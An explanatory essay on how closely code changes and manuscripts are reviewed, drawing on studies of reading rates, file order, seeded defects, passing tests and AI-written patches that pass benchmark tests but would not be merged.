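# How closely code and manuscripts are reviewed, and what trust in the author does to the checking

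## What is a review, and what can it check?

In a review, someone other than the author examines a piece of work before it is used or published. Software teams review code changes, and journals and conferences review manuscripts. In both settings, people rely on the reviewer to catch what the author missed, but the reviewer usually has far less time for the work than the author had.

Suppose a developer has twenty minutes to review a colleague's 400-line change. The automated tests pass, and the colleague has worked on the project for years and rarely breaks anything. Reading each line once, at three seconds a line, would take the full twenty minutes and leave no time to look at the surrounding code or ask the author a question. Approving the change takes one click. The purpose of the review determines what a sensible developer would do here and what the rest of the team can conclude from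 an approval.

The colleague's change is a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that its author submits for review before anyone merges it into the main version. In an accompanying description, the author explains what the change does and why. The reviewer mostly reads the diff, which shows the lines added and removed but leaves out most of the unchanged code they depend on. Meanwhile, a continuous integration (CI) system builds the program with the change, runs the automated tests and reports pass or fail. The reviewer comments on particular lines, and the author replies or revises, until the reviewer approves and somebody merges the change. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021), which covers 139 papers, lists three possible decisions: accept, reject, or ask for rework, which starts another round.

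More people handle a manuscript. The author submits it to a journal, where an editor picks referees, who are researchers in the field and normally unpaid, to review it and write reports. Each report recommends an outcome, which Mayden (2012), in *Peer Review*, lists as rejection, acceptance with minor revisions or acceptance with major revisions. The editor then decides, may overrule the referees, and is responsible for what the journal prints. In single-anonymous refereeing, the referees know who wrote the manuscript, but the authors do not know who the referees are. In double-anonymous refereeing, neither side knows who the other is. A few journals have instead adopted signed reviews, including the *British Medical Journal* in 1999. Refereeing has no general counterpart to CI. A referee reads an account of an experiment, and the experiment is usually not rerun during the review.

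### Formal inspection and modern review

The classic form of code review was much more elaborate than a pull request review. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described the procedure Fagan had developed at IBM. It had five operations: an overview where needed, individual preparation, the inspection meeting, rework and follow-up. A good-sized team had four people: a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), the designer, the coder and a tester. Before the meeting they studied the program, along with checklists of common errors and the signs of them. In the meeting a "reader" paraphrased the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. The others interrupted when they saw an error, and the moderator classified it and moved on. The meeting was "just to find errors", in Fagan's words, so nobody was to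 look for solutions. If the fixes touched more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

Fagan also reported that, for systems code, participants prepared at about 125 lines an hour and the meeting covered about 150. At those rates, the 400-line change would take each person a little over three hours of preparation and two hours forty minutes of meeting. The meeting would need two sessions, because Fagan capped sessions at two hours after finding that teams found fewer errors beyond that point. Four people would spend some 23 hours in total before anyone fixed anything. Business applications went faster. At the rates of a COBOL team at the insurer Aetna, the same change would take just under eighty minutes per person. The reviewer with twenty minutes is reading at 1,200 lines an hour. The comparison is rough because Fagan's line counts exclude comments and a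 diff includes them, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

Fagan defined error detection efficiency as the number of errors an inspection finds divided by the number in the product beforehand. He reported 82% for the design and code inspections at Aetna together, and about two thirds in a systems project. The true shares were probably lower, because the total can include only errors that somebody eventually noticed. Fagan was also reporting on his own method. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, supported the link between effort and results. It used several hundred inspections to relate effort per thousand lines to effectiveness, and the model was then used to recommend preparation times and reading rates.

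Hardly anyone sets a reading rate now. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) describe current practice as informal, tool-based, asynchronous and limited to code changes. In their logs of nine million reviews at Google, the median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer, and the median review took under four hours from start to finish. Over 80% of changes went through at most one round of resolving comments.

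Modern code review has dropped the separate preparation and the meeting that were part of Fagan's inspections. In the meeting, one person read the code aloud, which made it hard to skip a branch without the others noticing. A reviewer working alone can skip any part of the code. Fagan's teams also inspected code after it compiled cleanly but before its first unit test, so they had no test results to rely on, whereas today's reviewers often see that the tests have passed before they read any of the code.

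Teams moved from meetings to lighter review because meetings are slow to arrange, and a company whose 25,000 developers make 20,000 changes each workday could not convene four people over every one. Light review can still be thorough. A reviewer who spends twenty minutes on Google's median change reads 72 lines an hour, a slower pace than in Fagan's meetings. But the practice depends on keeping changes well under 400 lines.

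### What reviews are for

Fagan's inspection had one purpose, but modern review has several. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft about their motives for reviewing code (*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, 2013). Finding defects was the top motive for 44%. For 39% it was "code improvement", meaning readability, consistency and the removal of dead code rather than correctness. Fewer than one in ten said their top motive was spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, or sharing ownership of the code so that more than one person can look after it. Managers also mentioned gatekeeping, which means preventing anyone from slipping in a change unseen.

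Bacchelli and Bird then sorted 570 review comments. Code improvements made up 29% of them and defects 14%. Most of the defect comments were about small logic errors, and five were about security. Nearly faultless code would produce the same pattern, so these shares alone do not show that reviewers miss defects. The interviews are stronger evidence that they do. Developers complained of reviewers who looked for easy errors, and one developer with more than nine years at the company had seen quite a few reviews in which somebody commented on formatting and missed a security problem.

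Bacchelli and Bird suggest that this is because the purposes of review require different amounts of understanding. Their respondents rated finding defects as the most demanding, well above code improvement. This seems plausible, because a reviewer can see a clumsy name or an unused function in the diff, but has to know about an assumption in another file to see that a change breaks it.

A review that finds no bugs can still be a good one if its main goal is readable code. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company had introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, and *Critique*, Google's chapter on its review tool, still gives readability and maintainability as the main goal. Sadowski and colleagues also surveyed 44 Google developers about a recent change of theirs. All 44 agreed that code review at Google was valuable,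 although only two said that the comments on that change had found a bug.

Review can improve work before the reviewer reads it. *Appendix to Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (Greiler, Bird and colleagues, 2016) reports answers from 911 Microsoft developers, 94% of whom said their team required review before code was merged. About three quarters said they worked more thoroughly because they knew someone would look. This effect depends only on authors believing that someone will read their work carefully, so it presumably fades if they learn that nobody does.

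In twenty minutes, a reviewer can learn what a code change does, notice that half of it belongs in another module, and make sure that a second person knows it exists. The reviewer can't also trace what happens when two users save the same record at once, but colleagues may later treat the approval as evidence that someone checked this.

Refereeing also has more than one purpose, which Mayden gives as deciding whether an article should appear and improving it before it does. A referee can judge novelty, clarity and method from the text, but invented data can look much like real data. As an example of failure, Mayden cites the two fraudulent stem-cell papers by Hwang Woo-Suk that *Science* published.

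### Review depth and its proxies

Review depth means how much of the work a reviewer examines and how well they understand that part. Given 400 lines of code, a reviewer might scroll through them all and follow few, or skip 350 and thoroughly understand the 50 that handle payments. The shallowest review is rubber-stamping, which is approval with little or no examination.

The depth of a review is hard to observe. Researchers can test it with seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately added to a work to see how many reviewers find them. More often, researchers have only the verdicts, dates and comments that review tools and journals record.

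A verdict is weak evidence of how closely the work was reviewed, because an approval looks the same after an hour's study and after none. A rejection doesn't always mean that the reviewer found a fault, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study of pull requests opened by AI systems in which only 35.7% of the rejected ones reflected a clear failure by the system. Another study it cites found that a common reason for not merging was that a different pull request had already solved the problem.

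Waiting time mostly measures how long a change sits before anyone reads it. One developer told Greiler and colleagues that he would send out code, remind the reviewers about a day later, and knock on their door half a day after that. A change that waited a day and a half may then get five minutes' reading. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment on reviewing with automated help, measures time more carefully by separating the whole session from the time spent on the code and the time spent writing or reading comments. Even the time spent on the code is only an upper limit on how long the reviewer was paying attention.

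The number of comments in a review is an unreliable measure of its quality because too many other things affect it. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) describes an earlier study that used this measure, and another in which developers tied quality to thorough feedback and familiarity with the code. At Google, the average number of comments rose with the size of the change to a peak of 12.5, but that was for changes of about 1,250 lines, or one comment per hundred lines. Most changes there drew no comment beyond the approval.

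Developers in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as those who had been there longer. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that reviewers have less to ask about as developers gain experience. Comment counts alone cannot rule out that reviewers read experienced developers' code less closely.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of AI-generated pull requests, points out that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a trace, so a pull request with no comments may still have been reviewed. It also found that 28% of the human comments on such pull requests were meant to steer the AI system, so even a long thread may contain little evaluation.

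### Coding agents and mixed authorship

The author of the 400 lines may have had a coding agent write them. A coding agent is an AI system that edits a codebase and opens pull requests with varying human direction. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes how one works. A program sends the task to a language model, whose reply may contain requests to use tools, such as searching files, editing them or running the tests. The program carries out these requests, in some setups after asking the user's permission. It then adds the results to the record and queries the model again, until a reply marks the task as finished. Older completion tools only helped a developer write individual lines or blocks, as Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing with Coding Agents*.

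Authorship comes in degrees. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI assistance, where a person stays in charge and uses the tool for help, from AI authorship, where the system appears to have produced a substantial part of the change. An AI-written change, in this sense, is a pull request whose code came mainly from a generative model, whoever submits it. The prompter, the person who instructed the model, is usually responsible for the result, but may have rewritten half of it or read none of it. One pull request can contain both kinds of work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined each commit (a saved batch of edits) in pull requests where agents fixed previously merged work. Agents made every later commit in 76.4% of these pull requests, and someone else made at least one in the rest.

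Such mixtures are now common. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues found traces of agents in 72 to 76% of projects started after August 2025, against 26 to 33% of older ones. The traces rarely show how much the person did, and developers can switch some of them off. Reviewers therefore work from what *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls "visible artifacts", without fully knowing how the code was produced. Some projects have rules about who is responsible. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page bars agents from signing off on a contribution. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility. An "Assisted-by" tag names the tool but does not record how closely the submitter read the code.

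## How do developers read a pull request when time is short?

A developer with twenty minutes to review 400 changed lines has to decide which lines to read, in what order, and what to take on trust. Most studies infer these decisions from the comments and timestamps that review tools record. For *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) instead watched ten experienced developers carry out 25 reviews from their own work queues. The developers thought aloud on a video call and answered questions after each review. The changes ranged from 2 to 34,520 lines, although the largest was so long because of an automatically generated file.

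The reviewers did not always try to understand the whole change, and the study distinguishes four scopes of review. In a full review, the reviewer understood all of the change. A focused review covered chosen aspects, such as whether the overall approach made sense, or the parts in the reviewer's specialty. A partial review covered only some sections, sometimes because the reviewer stopped early. In a shallow review, the reviewer understood the change only superficially and judged it by other evidence, such as the tests or the expertise of the other reviewers. A team lead who had reviewed code for fifteen years said: "If the PR [pull request] is really really big, I trust in the CI." If all the tests passed, this reviewer assumed that the change did not affect the program's existing behaviour, which holds only for behaviour the tests cover.

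Reviewers had practical reasons for not checking everything themselves. One said they couldn't hold a large change in their head, and was willing to leave a question open that day as long as someone answered it before the approval. Another relied on fellow reviewers to look more closely at the parts that reviewer didn't fully understand. This only works if someone does look more closely, and two approvals don't show whether anyone did.

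Developers mostly read the diff from top to bottom when a pull request changed up to about 176 lines in six files. They tended to split up larger changes. Some read one commit, file or functional area at a time. Others went by difficulty. They either read the easy parts first, such as renamings and generated files, or started from what they saw as the core of the change and followed the data from there.

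Three of the observed changes were close to 400 lines. One reviewer started at the core of a 363-line change and left comments without approving it. Another alternated between reading a 467-line change from top to bottom and getting easy parts out of the way, then asked for revisions. The third approved a 421-line change but had already reviewed an earlier version, and explained, "I can take shortcuts." This reviewer did not really review files without comments, but read through the whole change at the end to check that it was consistent. Across all 25 observed reviews, none of the ten developers approved a change of more than 17 lines the first time they saw it.

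Besides reading the code, the reviewers used the title and description in 21 of the 25 reviews, the issue tracker (the project's list of bugs and requests) in 11, and the existing discussion in 10. They tried the change out themselves in only four. They often used this material and earlier talks with the author to form an expectation of what the code would look like, then checked the code against it. One said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see. So I'll just approve it." This makes reviewing much faster, but if the reviewer and the author agreed on a flawed solution beforehand, the code will match the expectation and the flaw will probably get through.

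The researchers chose people whom others recommended as great reviewers or who had long experience, so these are the shortcuts of strong reviewers, who mostly took them on purpose. One participant thought that being observed might have made them more thorough than usual. The changes were real and nobody knew how many defects they contained, so the study can't show how many the reviewers missed by taking shortcuts.

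### How much there is to review

Most changes are far smaller than 400 lines. At Google, the median change is 24 lines, more than a tenth of changes touch a single line, and about nine in ten touch fewer than ten files. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier medians of 44 lines at the chip maker AMD and 263 at the telecoms company Lucent, with several Microsoft products in between. Open-source projects had medians of 11 to 32 lines.

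The median Google developer reviews four changes a week, and the median time spent reviewing is 2.6 hours a week, which works out to about forty minutes per change. This estimate is rough, since dividing two medians doesn't necessarily give the median time per change, and the logs count pauses of up to ten minutes as reviewing time. Still, it suggests that twenty minutes is a fairly normal time for a review, and that the example is difficult because of the number of lines.

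Authors spend much longer waiting for a review than reviewers spend reading the change. At Google, the median wait for a first response is under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. The median time to approval was between 14.7 and 19.8 hours in three Microsoft projects, and 24 hours in another study of the company. Most changes at Google have one reviewer. Microsoft's projects had a median of up to four invited reviewers, but typically two took part.

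The Microsoft developers surveyed by Greiler and colleagues ranked slow feedback as their biggest problem with code review, followed by review size and lack of time. About 39% reviewed code at least once a day, and 21% did so several times a day. Most respondents also wrote code for others to review, so the people who want quick feedback are largely the same people who lack the time to give it. One team lead had just received a change so big that it took at least an hour "to even look over". Another developer complained of changes so hard to follow that the author ends up explaining everything and the reviewer can only repeat it back.

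Even so, 80% of the respondents said they were thorough when reviewing other people's work, and only 2% disagreed. When asked what they consulted besides the diff, about 36% said they often or always looked at source code outside the review, 40% sometimes did, and 24% rarely or never did. A reviewer who reads only the diff, however thoroughly, can miss a problem that the change causes in another file.

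Bacchelli and Bird found 78 comments about defects in their Microsoft sample, and only six of them raised a high-level issue. Code improvements were the most common category of comment, followed by questions and answers about what the change did and why. A tester told them that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time".

Familiarity with the code makes a large difference when time is short. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of developers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. A developer with twenty minutes to review an unfamiliar module might well spend most of that time learning what the module is for. In the same survey, 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. Some interviewees admitted to looking only for obvious bugs in code outside their own area. Bacchelli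 and Bird advise teams against relying on review to find deep defects.

### What size and file order do to detection

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli seeded defects in code to test whether large changes get worse reviews. Company records cannot show this, because nobody knows how many defects a real change contained. Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, reviewed three changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The first change had 31 lines and three defects. The other two had 233 lines with ten defects and 490 lines with nine. The reviewers had no time limit. On average, they found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

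Some defects are harder to see than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared how often reviewers found the same kind of defect in the small change and the 490-line change. Both contained calls with two arguments in the wrong order. Three quarters of the reviewers noticed the swap in the small change, but only about a third noticed any given swap in the large one.

A swapped argument is an example of what the study calls a delocalized defect, which a reviewer can find only by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The call looks fine on its own, and the mistake shows only when the reviewer compares it with the function's definition. This puts a load on working memory, which holds information while a person is using it. Forty-five of the developers took a working memory test, and those with higher scores found somewhat more delocalized defects (a correlation of 0.24, where 0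 means no association and 1 a perfect one). For all other defects, the correlation was practically zero.

Time spent reviewing mattered more. In the study's statistical model, each additional 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect found. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes had overloaded the reviewers or the reviewers had put in too little effort. The difference affects how a team should respond, because more time would help a reviewer who gave up early but might do little for one who cannot keep seven files in mind.

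The experiment also varied the order in which the tool displayed the parts of a change, on the theory that reviewers would do better with related parts next to each other. In one comparison, 18 people found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the order predicted to be better and 5.5 with the one predicted to be worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another comparison gave mixed results.

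There is better evidence that a file's place in the list matters. The widely used review tools GitHub and Gerrit list changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Only about 12% had received any review comment from a person, though some reviewers may have read others without commenting. Files further down the list drew fewer comments than files near the top. This held after the researchers accounted for the size of each file's changes and for test files, which tend to come late in the alphabet and get few comments anyway. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), a blog post on the study, puts the decline at around 16% per file.

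To rule out the possibility that the later files simply had fewer problems, Fregnan and colleagues asked 106 developers to review a change of five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the developers, the two defective files were swapped. One defect was an unchecked corner case in which the code did not give customers at membership level 2 a discount described in the documentation. Developers were much more likely to find it in the first file than in the last. The other defect was a missing "break" statement, which doubled the shipping cost to the United Kingdom. Developers also found this one more often in the first file, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

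| Seeded defect | Where it was | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped arguments (Baum and colleagues) | 31-line change | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Swapped arguments, two separate cases | 490-line change | 8 to 10 of 25 (32–40%) |
| Unchecked corner case (Fregnan and colleagues) | First of five files | 34 of 56 (61%) |
| Unchecked corner case | Last of five files | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | First of five files | 26 of 50 (52%) |
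| Missing "break" | Last of five files | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The effect was clear for only one of the two defects, which is weak evidence for a general rule, but the tool's timings support it. The first file was on the screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. When asked afterwards, about three quarters of the developers said the defect's position had not influenced them. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that comments tail off because reviewers stop when they run out of time or energy, or when they feel they have nothing useful left to add. If so, the files that come last in alphabetical order get less attention.

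Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 merged pull requests. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so the odds for a file in a ten-file pull request were roughly half those for a file in a two-file one. Files listed later were also slightly more likely to need fixing afterwards, with 61.5% of those in thirtieth place needing a fix compared with 56.7% of those in first. But the researchers used a crude measure of missed bugs. They counted a file as having one if the next pull request to touch it changed it in a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix" or "error", and more than half of all the files met this test. The evidence linking a file's position to later bugs is therefore too weak to rely on, though the drop in comments seems solid.

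The detection rates in the table are a poor estimate for any particular team. They come from people who were making an effort. Fregnan and colleagues left out anyone who wrote no remarks and spent less than ten minutes, which would exclude most rubber-stamping. Baum and colleagues told their participants to look only for errors of correctness, held a prize draw among the more efficient half, and lost many of the less practised reviewers partway through. All of this should push the rates up, but the participants also did not know the code and could not question its author, which should push them down. The rates do show that a competent developer can review a change in earnest and still miss a plain error. In the file-order experiment, 30 of the 106 developers found neither defect.

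A second reviewer would help, though less than if the two reviewers' chances of finding a defect were independent. With independent chances of 36% each, at least one of them would find a defect in the last file 59% of the time. But they may well both start at the top of the same list and tire at the same point, and each may leave the difficult parts to the other. Telling reviewers what to concentrate on may help more. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite research on security vulnerabilities by Braz and others, which found that focused reviews made reviewers better at detecting defects.

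### Twenty minutes for 400 lines

In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers took an average of 8.5 minutes over the 31-line change, including the time to write their remarks, or about 220 lines an hour. They took 24 minutes over the 490-line change, which is more than 1,200 lines an hour, or about 400 lines in twenty minutes. Much of the larger change was code that the author had only moved, which is quick to read. The average reviewer still found only about a third of the defects in the larger change.

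A reviewer reading 220 lines an hour would cover 73 lines in twenty minutes and need an hour and fifty minutes for all 400. Fagan's inspection teams, at 150 lines an hour, would have covered 50 lines in twenty minutes. Even reviewers who kept to 220 lines an hour missed two defects in five.

Suppose that the change alters how an online shop calculates discounts. The new calculation takes up 40 lines, and another 100 lines adjust the places that call it. There are 150 lines of tests, and the remaining 110 are renamed variables and generated configuration. A sensible reviewer might start from the core, as some of the experienced ones did, and spend the time like this:

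| Part of the change | Lines | Minutes | How the reviewer reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, linked issue, test results | – | 4 | Reads for context |
| Discount calculation | 40 | 11 | Carefully, at about 220 lines an hour |
| Code that calls the calculation | 100 | 5 | Skims, at 1,200 lines an hour |
| Tests | 150 | 0 | Does not read |
| Renamings and configuration | 110 | 0 | Does not read |

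This plan is reasonable, but it leaves 260 of the 400 lines unread. The reviewer knows that the tests pass but has not seen what they check. A call with two arguments in the wrong order would be among the 100 skimmed lines, and most of Baum's reviewers missed that kind of mistake in the larger change, even though they could take as long as they liked.

The reviewer could instead start with the tests, as two of the developers whom Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed sometimes do, because tests show what the author intended. But reading all 150 lines of them at the careful pace would take 41 minutes, and even a skim would take more than the five minutes meant for the calling code. The reviewer could also ask the author to split the change, but that would mean another round of review and another wait. A reviewer who has worked on the discount code before will get further in the same time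 than one who has not, and one who knows the author may decide that the tests don't need reading. None of these plans leaves time to open the files outside the diff, where an unchanged monthly sales report may still be applying the old discount.

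## What do passing tests tell a reviewer?

In the twenty-minute plan, the reviewer leaves 150 lines of tests unread and relies on the CI system's report that they pass. An automated test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. The test's author writes this comparison, which is called an assertion. A pass shows that the program gave the expected result for that input, but the author may have expected the wrong result.

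Suppose the shop wants to take 10% off orders of £100 or more, and the developer misreads this as orders over £100. The code reduces the price if the total is greater than 100 and otherwise leaves it alone. The developer then writes three tests:

| Order total | Price the test expects | Price the shop wants |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | £50 | £50 |
| £150 | £135 | £135 |
| £100 | £100 | £90 |

All three tests pass. The test for £100 is based on the developer's misunderstanding, so it passes only because the code is wrong. If a colleague later corrects the code, this test will fail, and the colleague may conclude that the correction was the error.

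Teams often judge their tests by line coverage, the percentage of lines of code that run during the tests. The tests for £50 and £150 bring it to 100%, because one order gets the discount and the other doesn't, but neither checks an order of exactly £100. Coverage also counts a line that runs even if no assertion depends on the result, so it would stay at 100% if the developer deleted every assertion. Low coverage is a useful warning, since no test can have checked a line that never ran, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the code works.

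Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, describe a case from Django, a framework for building websites. The code had to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. Django's test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 AI-written versions that didn't convert other kinds of password passed the test. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives another Django example, in which the developers tested a function directly but never ran the web-link code that depends on its output. A patch could pass without including a change that the web-link code needed.

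### The inference from a pass

How far a pass should reassure the reviewer depends on how likely a defect was beforehand and how many defects the tests would catch. Let p be the chance that a change is defective before anyone runs the tests, and c the share of defective changes that the tests reject. Assume that sound changes always pass. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a defect after a pass:

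P(defect | pass) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

Suppose each of 1,000 changes has a 10% chance of a defect, and one set of tests catches 70% of the defective changes while another, which repeats the author's mistakes, catches only 20%.

| Out of 1,000 changes | Tests catch 70% | Tests catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes that fail | 70 | 20 |
| Defective changes that pass | 30 | 80 |
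| Sound changes that pass | 900 | 900 |
| Chance of a defect after a pass | 3.2% | 8.2% |

Passing the better tests cuts the chance of a defect by about two thirds, while passing the others cuts it by less than a fifth. The CI system reports the same pass in both cases, so a reviewer who hasn't looked at the tests can't tell which figure applies. The chance of a defect after a pass also depends on the starting estimate. If 30% of changes were defective, 11.4% of those that passed the better tests would still be defective, more than the 10% in the first example before testing.

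In practice, sound changes sometimes fail their tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests in a pull request can be overly strict, because developers write them to validate one specific change. If 5% of sound changes failed, the chance that a passing change is defective would rise only from 3.2% to 3.4%, but the chance that a failing change is defective would drop from 100% to about 61%.

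The number c is the hard one to know, but teams can estimate it by mutation testing, which introduces small faults into the code, such as a minus in place of a plus, and counts how many make a test fail. This is the seeded-error method applied to tests instead of reviewers. It shows whether the tests respond to changes in the code, but it assumes the existing code is correct. In the discount example, one likely mutation would replace "greater than 100" with "at least 100", which is what the shop wanted. The mistaken test would fail, and the tool would count this as a caught fault.

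### How reviewers treat test code

A reviewer could find the mistaken assertion by reading the tests, but reviewers discuss tests less than the code being tested. In *When Testing Meets Code Review*, Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 300,000 reviews from the open-source projects Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, leaving out reviews without comments. When a change contained both tests and production code (the code that users run), 29% of test files received a comment, compared with 43% of production files. When a change contained only tests, 48% of the files received one, so reviewers seem willing to discuss tests when they have no production code to review alongside them.

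Tests don't seem to need less review than other code. In the same projects, whether a file was a test barely predicted whether it would later need a bug fix. Spadini and colleagues also classified 600 review comments on test files. By their percentages, about 5% were about which paths through the code the tests ran, and a little over 3% were about assertions. One of the 12 developers they interviewed would have liked to start reviews with the tests but said they were usually very bad, because authors "test what they implemented and not what they should have implemented".

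*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on six large GitHub projects and found a smaller gap. When a pull request changed both test and production files, 27% of the test files and 36% of the production files received comments, so the odds of receiving comments were 1.54 times as high for production files. Only about a quarter of first comments were on a test file.

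Reading the tests first helps reviewers find mistakes in them. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) asked 92 developers to review changes to a small Java program with seeded errors in both the tests and the production code. Developers who saw the tests first still missed most of the bugs in them, but they found 40%, against 17% for those who saw the production code first. They found 28% of the production bugs, against 33%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But they found only 8% of the maintainability problems in the production code, against 21%. Both groups took about seven minutes, so reading the tests first seems to have shifted reviewers' attention rather than increased it.

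Continuous integration may make reviewers comment less. Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020), in *The silent helper*, studied 685 GitHub projects that adopted Travis CI, a continuous integration service. Developers discussed pull requests less afterwards. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* puts the drop at about one review comment per pull request. A fall in the number of updates to the pull requests did not explain the drop, and Cassee and colleagues conclude that developers were doing the same amount of work with less communication. Reviewers may have commented less because they no longer had to point out code that didn't compile, or because they looked less closely once the tests had passed. A count of comments can't distinguish these explanations.

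Sun and colleagues found that in two of their six projects, Pandas and Spark, reviewers commented on a smaller share of the changed test files as soon as the project adopted GitHub's own CI service. In three others, the monthly median share was at or near zero both before and after adoption, so it could hardly fall. Across all six projects, the researchers found no statistically significant shift of attention towards production code. They found one only when they left out VS Code, whose reviewers almost never comment on tests. The evidence that CI reduces reviewers' attention to tests is therefore at most suggestive.

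A pass can also prompt people to review. Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, found that passing builds were more likely to be followed by new review participation. A developer surveyed for *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) said, "we do not even start reviews before CI is green." Others in the survey said CI let them concentrate on logic, security and design. This division of labour is sensible as long as somebody also checks what the tests assert.

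### AI-written patches that pass

Researchers have measured on a large scale the problems that passing tests miss, because many AI systems have attempted the same programming tasks. *SWE-bench* (2023) is a benchmark of 2,294 tasks drawn from real pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. An AI system receives the project's code and a bug report or feature request, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The task counts as solved if the patch passes tests based on the developers' own pull request, which the system can't see. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked for quality.

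Code that passes these tests is often still not acceptable to the project's maintainers. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. The main results concern the pull requests that had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the results cover models from mid-2024 to late 2025.

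The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After METR scaled the AI results to allow for this strictness, the share of AI patches that the maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Roughly half of the passing patches were not good enough to merge. Some were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem.

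The models had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human developer could usually revise after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do. The maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. They also had no CI results to consult and had to rely on METR's assurance that the patches had passed.

Other studies looked only at how the patches behaved. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of such studies, gives its counts. Of 877 patches that had passed, 68 (about 8%) failed when the 2025 study's researchers ran all the developers' available tests. They also compared each patch with the developers' own fix on newly generated inputs, and 260 behaved differently.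 They inspected 77 of those by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The uncertain cases make the true share of faulty patches hard to estimate, but it is clearly above zero, even on a benchmark that people had checked.

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write additional tests. Some ran lines of code that the existing tests had missed, and others were meant to reject plausible but flawed fixes that GPT-5 had also written. The team applied the new tests to 11,041 patches that had passed the existing ones. These patches came from the 30 leading systems at the end of 2025, including systems built on Doubao-Seed-Code, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude 4 Sonnet. About 20% of the patches (2,184) failed. In a sample of 100 failed patches, 47 had logic errors and 35 fixed the main case but overlooked others.

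Extending coverage contributed little to this result. The first batch of new tests rejected at least one patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests for lines that had not yet run raised this to 198, and tests aimed at the flawed fixes raised it to 251. But in 53 tasks the new tests were at first too strict because they required details of the developers' own fix, and the researchers had to correct them. Some of the remaining 2,184 rejections may be wrong for the same reason.

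The score of the top system, which used Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% with the new tests. If every patch that either set of tests rejected was wrong, 37.8% of the system's patches were wrong, and the original tests had caught 56% of those. The formula then gives a 21% chance that a passing patch from this system was wrong. The projects' own developers wrote the original tests, and the system had not seen them.

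### When the code and the tests have the same author

A coding agent often writes the tests as well as the code. If it treats "£100 or more" as "over £100", both will probably contain the mistake, just as they did when a human developer wrote them. The tests may catch a crash or a misspelt variable, but they are much less likely to catch a misreading of the task, so c is low for the defects that a reviewer can't see by comparing the code with its tests.

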